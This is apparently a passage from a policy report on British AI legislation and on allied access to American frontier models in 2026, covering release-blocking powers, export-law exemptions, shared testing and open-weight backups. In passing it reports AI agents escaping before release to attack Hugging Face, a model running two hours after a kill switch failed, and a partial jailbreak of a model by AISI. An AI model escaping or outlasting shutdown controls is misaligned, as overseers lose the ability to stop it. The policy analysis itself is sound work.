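By October the government sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech on 12 October (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services.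 Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (quoted in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill, and commentators disagree about how far it goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower clause that would let the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what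 the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Both articles are opinion pieces, and Miller has reason to want a stricter rule because his own company monitors its AI agents for this kind of behaviour. The trade publication Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* also describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, so Miller's reading seems more accurate. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment mainly gives a power to inspect and test, and she does not mention a power to stop a launch.

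| Proposal | Power over models | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Peer in the Lords, June 2026 | Delay or prevent a launch in the UK | AISI |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Prior approval for high-risk systems | A new oversight body, with AISI given a legal basis |
| Commons committee | Require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, suspend services | A new regulator, separate from AISI |
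| Government amendment, October 2026 | Gather information about AI incidents, and possibly inspect and test | The government |

Ministers do not appear to have introduced a separate AI bill by early December 2026. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He offered companies AISI's help with this but did not say he would make them accept it, according to 10 Downing Street. He wants other countries to agree to similar principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

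### Would developers stop sharing, or avoid Britain?

Companies voluntarily give AISI access to things that might be hard to specify in a law, such as early checkpoints and unreleased safeguards. A company that was legally required to hand over a model might provide only the minimum and deal with AISI through its lawyers.

But after Mythos 5.1, AISI "can no longer take privileged access for granted" anyway, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it. A legal power could also stay in reserve while cooperation continues, as in the EU, where the Commission still prefers discussions to formal demands. And developers would still want to hear about the flaws AISI finds.

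Developers could also launch later in Britain or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no AI statute, so companies evidently have other reasons to delay. The EU has much stricter rules, but its figure is only four points higher, which suggests that regulation has had a modest effect on releases so far. However, the figures don't measure how important each release was, and a security team would mind losing one Mythos model far more than several minor updates. Developers may also become more cautious now that the Commission can fine them.

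### Would testers become cautious licensors?

An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will get the blame. If the official delays a useful model for three months, few people will notice what they missed. Officials who can block a release therefore tend to have more reason to say no than yes.

The power to block a release could also change the testing. AISI can currently report an unfinished result, such as its partial jailbreak of Fable 5. If such a report could block a major product, the developer would challenge it. AISI's staff might then leave out anything they could not defend in court, or describe every weakness as serious to protect themselves.

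Under the Commons committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. This is better than having AISI license models, because its researchers could admit uncertainty without having to decide what happens to the product. But developers would still have a reason to withhold information from AISI, since anything they shared could reach the regulator.

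A time limit would also help, because officials could not block a model simply by failing to finish their work. The voluntary US review lasts up to 30 days, and a British power to delay could likewise expire after a set period unless the regulator published reasons for extending it.

### Does Britain have enough leverage?

If a British regulator delayed a model, the developer would lose some sales for a few weeks. British companies rely on foreign models, so they would fall behind competitors abroad that could use the delayed model. Britain could copy the EU's fines based on worldwide turnover, but a company might leave a small market rather than risk such a fine. The US government might also object, since CAISI's remit includes opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome.

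Britain would have more influence if it acted with others, because a developer could ignore a delay in Britain more easily than one that also applied across the EU. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in September to work with Britain and Canada on evaluating models, according to Fladgate. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could also gain leverage by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. That would take years, so a law passed next year would have to work without that leverage.

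California has a much stronger position because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September asking experts for ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws and advancing plans for a "kill switch" for rogue models. But a kill switch can fail even when a government has authority over the developer. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

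### Would these powers have helped in 2026?

A British regulator with the power to delay releases could have kept Fable 5 from British users on 9 June. AISI would have had time to find out whether its jailbreak could complete a long attack, and Anthropic might have repaired the weakness before launching in Britain. The delay would have given Britain only partial protection, because Anthropic could still have launched everywhere else. A criminal with an account in another country could have used the model against a British hospital whose own security staff had no access to it.

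The power to block or delay a release would not have helped British customers three days later, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. They needed the model to keep running, and a law that lets Britain block a model cannot ensure that. Kelly makes the same point about a British kill switch, which would deal with dangerous systems but leave British firms dependent on foreign technology.

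AISI wanted Mythos 5.1 and did not get it. A legal right to demand models on the British market would not have helped, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for American organisations. Parliament could go further and bar a company from selling any model in Britain unless it gives AISI access to every new one. Under such a law, ministers would have had to threaten to take Claude away from all its British customers to test a version none of them could buy. Anthropic would also have had to choose between British law and the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI.

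None of the three powers would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped before any release. The Commons committee therefore wants its regulator to be able to pause risky training and testing too. A British regulator could enforce such a pause at a laboratory in London, but would find it very hard to do so in San Francisco, where it has no authority over the building or the staff.

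The powers would be most useful against an ordinary failure, in which a developer launches a model in Britain too early, AISI has good evidence of a serious flaw, and a few more weeks would be enough to repair it. Something close to that happened with Fable 5 before the US order, which is a reasonable safety argument for legislation. Ministers should not expect the same law to secure British access to American models.

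### What Anthropic asked for, and what it signed

In June, Anthropic called for a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had just lost its newest product, so it had an obvious reason to praise due process, but it was also endorsing a power that a government could use against Anthropic's own models.

As written, the EU's procedure comes fairly close to this description. Officials have to explain why they want access to a model, and a company can respond to the findings before being fined. But the standard for a recall, "necessary and appropriate", is too vague for a developer to learn much about what would lead to one. Transparency would be difficult in a British system because AISI cannot publish the details of a jailbreak that still works, though it could show them privately to the developer and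 to a court.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed that developers coordinate on safety. In response, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that AI companies seeking both new rules and an exemption from competition law might be "moat digging", or protecting themselves from rivals. Large companies can afford lawyers and outside testers more easily than start-ups can, so if Parliament wants to avoid shielding them from competition, a law should apply only to the most capable models.

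On 29 September, Anthropic and five other technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through strong internal controls, set up teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026).

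The companies and the government have since agreed that the companies will have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and that the committee will hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. The committee will judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

The accord could still improve safety, because an auditor inside a company may see a problem during training, months before AISI receives the model. But the companies hire the auditors, and iDNES.cz mentions no penalty for missing a deadline and no way for the committee to stop a release. The commitments it describes give no role to foreign institutes such as AISI.

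Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. It would cover only models already on sale, so it wouldn't let either company test the other's models before release.

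## What could make allies' access more secure?

In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order cut off allied users' access to two models. In September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not get access to Mythos 5.1, probably because of a request from the White House. Allies could try to protect themselves with guarantees between governments, exemptions in US export law, shared testing, better contracts and local servers, or models they can run themselves. Most of these measures would have helped in only one of the two cases.

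### Guarantees between governments

Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, make the fullest proposal in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate standing assurances of access, like those governments already use for energy and defence supplies. An agreement would include published criteria for restricting a model, a promise to consult allies first, exemptions for allies, and remedies if they lose access anyway. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) stresses that the guarantees should come from governments, because an export order overrides a commercial contract.

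The United States imposed the June controls without consulting its Five Eyes or NATO allies, according to Social Cyber. With even a day's notice, British firms could have moved their automated tools to an older model before the weekend. But American officials thought they were dealing with an emergency, and they might have feared that attackers would hear of the deadline and use the model heavily until then. Any agreement the United States signed would probably let it skip consultation in an emergency.

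A guarantee that covered testing would have protected AISI's access better in September. The White House could still have asked developers to hold models back from AISI, but that would have broken a published promise to an ally, and Anthropic could have cited the promise in its reply.

The two countries already have a looser agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* behind their 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal, in which they "intend to collaborate" on AI and to use their expertise in evaluations to advance their collective security. It did not prevent either of the 2026 disputes. AISI's restored access has an even looser basis, which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described as a long-standing relationship built on trust, according to The Indian Express.

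The United States would want something in return for a firmer promise of access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to secure a framework for a huge AI data centre campus. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies bargain with their own industrial strengths, such as the Dutch company ASML's lead in machines that print advanced chips. Britain has nothing as hard to replace, so it would probably bargain better in a coalition with countries that do.

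Even a signed guarantee might not convince the allies. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think the credibility problem is worse for AI, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. A political agreement would also leave the export statute unchanged, so a later president could order another cut-off.

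### Exemptions for allies in export law

An exemption written into the export regulations would be firmer than a diplomatic promise, because officials would have to change the regulations to stop honouring it. The regulations already sort countries into lettered groups. A new rule on advanced chips, in force since 19 November 2026, uses two of these groups, A:1 and A:5, to decide which countries' chip designers can qualify for easier treatment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify by this route because Israel is in neither group. An exemption that reused these groups could therefore leave out a close American partner.

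The nearest precedent for AI models is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Its worldwide controls on model weights included an exception to limit disruption for allies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Eighteen close allies would have received preferential access. Some other allies objected to being placed in the middle tier.

The November chip rule formally removed both the control on weights and the exception, so there is now no general rule on models that Britain could be exempted from. The Commerce Department can still restrict a single company by letter, as it did in June. A useful exemption would have to cover those letters too, or the department could bypass it by sending another.

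The defence trade exemption for AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is a more detailed model. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) introduced the exemption in August 2024, and the final version appeared on 30 December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026). Approved organisations in the three countries, known as authorised users, can send each other most defence equipment without a licence. Canada is not a member of AUKUS but gets faster licensing.

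The United States can exclude particularly sensitive items from the AUKUS export control exemption by putting them on a list, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade*. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* says the final rule confirms that British government departments and agencies can take part, and that officials will review the list of excluded items every year for the first five years.

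A similar scheme would suit Mythos 5, because Anthropic supplies it only to organisations it has vetted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June already listed approved organisations in an annex, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. An allied version could add a second annex naming AISI, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the operators of essential services. Each organisation would have to pay for the checks and keep records, which a small water company might struggle to do. The bigger weakness is that a model with unusual hacking abilities would be an obvious candidate for the excluded list.

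Fable 5 was open to the public, so the effect of an exemption for Britain would have depended on how it defined a British user. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* notes that restricting a model by location is technically simpler than restricting it by nationality. If the June order had exempted accounts in Britain, Anthropic might have kept them open, but the risk of diversion would have remained because location is easy to fake. An exemption for British citizens would have failed because Anthropic could not check nationality.

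An export exemption would not have got Mythos 5.1 to AISI in September, because no licence requirement was in force. At most, it would have made Anthropic less worried about the possible consequences of refusing the White House.

### Shared testing and common standards

Institutes can share the work by accepting each other's results or by testing a model at the same time. If AISI accepted American results, developers would have less to do and fewer people would handle an unreleased model. But Britain would lose its independent check and would sometimes rely on a classified American benchmark. Testing at the same time keeps that check and avoids the wait that the White House wanted.

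Under their 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes planned to test a publicly accessible model first, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. By the end of that year, they had moved on to unreleased models. The wider international network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could already download. Exercises on public models help testers compare methods, but they don't require a developer to trust a foreign government with an unreleased model.

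Accepting another country's results is harder, because testers do not yet define key terms the same way. RUSI, a British defence think tank, held a meeting of about 40 experts, and its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* says there is no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. An institute that reports "full access" might have sent the model questions or examined its internal workings. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* proposes standard levels of access and common security rules, including limits on how long testers keep a model. Such rules might reassure American officials who worry about what happens to a model in London.

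Britain and Canada took a small step in this direction in October 2026. They agreed to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, exchange information through Five Eyes channels, and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Their statement does not commit either country to accept the other's test results, and it cannot give them access to American models.

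Shared testing is fairly cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of independent testing and the skilled staff it needs at tens of millions of dollars a year, which Britain already spends on AISI. But shared testing would have made little difference in June, because British and American testers had both examined Fable 5 before the order. If AISI had also tested Anthropic's repairs, its findings might have reassured Washington sooner, but Lutnick would still have decided when to lift the controls.

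Simultaneous testing would have solved AISI's problem in September, but only for as long as the White House allowed the testing. The two institutes' 2024 agreement did not stop the White House from making its request.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rules that cover far more countries than two or three allies. At the United Nations in September he proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, with Britain as an "honest broker". He said this would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best nation to lead on global regulation, NDTV Profit reported.

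President Trump rejected worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) notes that he has argued American developers should largely police themselves. Burnham can still seek agreement among other countries, and common standards might help institutes accept each other's results. The standards could also set a threshold for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, which nobody had in June. But unless the United States joined, they would not bind the government that controls access to most of the leading closed models. Even if it joined, a safety standard would not entitle anyone to use a model.

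### Contracts and servers on British soil

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* lists £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from two American developers. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind said only that it would "look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models.

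These promises are valuable to the lab, and they show that American developers were willing to supply a new British institution soon after the dispute over AISI. But model credits are prepaid use of a service, so they are worth little if the developer has to switch it off. Under an order like the one in June, the lab, like every other foreign customer, would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it could have spent its credits only on older models. The announcement mentions no protection against that.

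Customers can easily ask for better contracts, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend clauses that require notice and help with moving to another model. Such clauses would have failed in June, because Anthropic itself had only hours' notice. A contract might have been more useful to AISI in September. The White House's request had no legal force, so it would probably not have excused Anthropic from a contractual duty to supply Mythos 5.1 for testing. But developers would probably refuse such a duty or insist on an exception for government requests, and Washington could turn a request into an order.

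Running a model in Britain also gives less protection than it might seem. Suppose a hospital uses a Claude model on servers in Manchester. If Anthropic or an American cloud company operates the service, a US order to stop the service applies to that company wherever its servers are. If the hospital has its own copy of the weights, Anthropic must first have exported them, and US law covers that export more clearly than it covers ordinary use of a model. The hospital might also need American permission to pass the copy to another British organisation.

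US law can also cover the chips in the servers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November chip rule puts duties on data centre operators outside the United States. Chips already installed abroad may need new American authorisation if the operator starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Restricted customers are those with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau and certain other countries, so the rule does not stop a Manchester hospital from using its own servers.

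The rule still matters to Britain as a precedent. WilmerHale says BIS, the US export control agency, appears to be claiming wider authority over cloud computing than before, and notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it that authority. A court might therefore limit the rule. If it survives, a future administration could try to extend it to other customers.

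A local copy of a closed model would be harder to switch off remotely. If the US government ordered Britain to stop using it, ministers would have time to decide whether to obey, though Britain could lose access to every later model if they refused. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic capacity to run models for government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

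Getting a developer to hand over its weights may be harder than paying for the servers, because a copy in Manchester would be another target for thieves. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models.

### National and open-weight models

British servers offer more independence if they run a model that no American company controls. Most of the government's £1.6 billion for sovereign AI is for its hardware plan, which includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chip, according to Hansard. The plan also includes a £750 million national supercomputer, due in 2030.

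In October the UK government added £120 million to its Sovereign AI Fund, partly to support robotics and advanced manufacturing (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). (The article gives the sums in euros, but its dollar conversion matches pounds.) This money could make Britain a stronger supplier of AI technology, but little of it is for building a substitute for Claude.

Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that the Alan Turing Institute could lead the training of a national model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". He said it could draw on data from the BBC and the Met Office, the national weather service, and would respect copyright. The minister promised only to take the idea to her department and reply later.

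His figure is plausible for a useful model but not for a rival to Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training programmes for 2026 frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and that late 2027 models may cost $1 billion to $3 billion. But a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than $10 million in 2026. Adapting an existing open-weight model to British needs would also cost less than $10 million. A few million pounds could therefore buy a model that summarises case files or answers questions about benefits.

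Britain also lacks the computing power. Isambard-AI, its supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, planned for release in late 2026. The model's performance will be better evidence of what Britain can build than any estimate.

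Pooling money with other countries would help, though perhaps not enough. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford's AI governance researchers, estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, so a project using all of the EU's capacity would have a fifteenth of the American total. In *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why*, the United States Studies Centre in Sydney argued against a national attempt.

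Allies can get a more capable model sooner by downloading an open-weight one. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on hacking tasks, and in July 2026 it and CAISI assessed a stronger one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The table, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's account, shows how far Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models.

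| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws exploited far enough to run an attacker's code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, so the gap on this test looks more like months than years. The gap may be even smaller in practice for a defender without trusted access, because the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards and an ordinary customer of Fable 5 cannot do that. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which makes it more useful to both defenders and criminals.

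An ally can keep weights it has already downloaded, but Kimi K3 is very large, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which most organisations would have to rent. China could also stop its companies from publishing their next models. The United States has reportedly considered restricting American access to Chinese open-weight models, and the University of Surrey warns that if allies had to do the same, the US government would control both their main supply and their backup. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough computers to run them.

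In June, an open-weight backup would have kept much routine work going, though it could not have fully replaced Mythos 5 for finding software flaws. Kimi K3 came out a month too late to help. In September, AISI needed to examine Mythos 5.1 itself, because it could not learn how that model behaved by testing a British or Chinese one.

### The five remedies and the two cases

The table assumes that Washington or the developers had already agreed to any remedy that needed their consent.

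| Remedy | June: the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | September: AISI's missed test of Mythos 5.1 | Who could still override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees between governments | Some help: possible notice, unless Washington declared an emergency | Probably, if the guarantee covered testing | The US president |
| Exemptions in export law | Yes for vetted Mythos users, if the exemption covered letters to single companies; uncertain for Fable | Little help, because no export control was in force | The Commerce Department, by changing the rule or excluding a model |
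| Shared testing | Little help, except perhaps in checking the repairs sooner | Yes, if both institutes tested at once | The White House or the developer |
| Contracts and local hosting | No for contracts and hosted services; possibly for a local copy of the weights | Possibly, if a contract required access for testing | The US government, through the developer and perhaps the chips |
| National or open-weight models | Some help with routine work, less with advanced cyber defence | No | Nobody for copies already downloaded; China or the United States for later models and chips |
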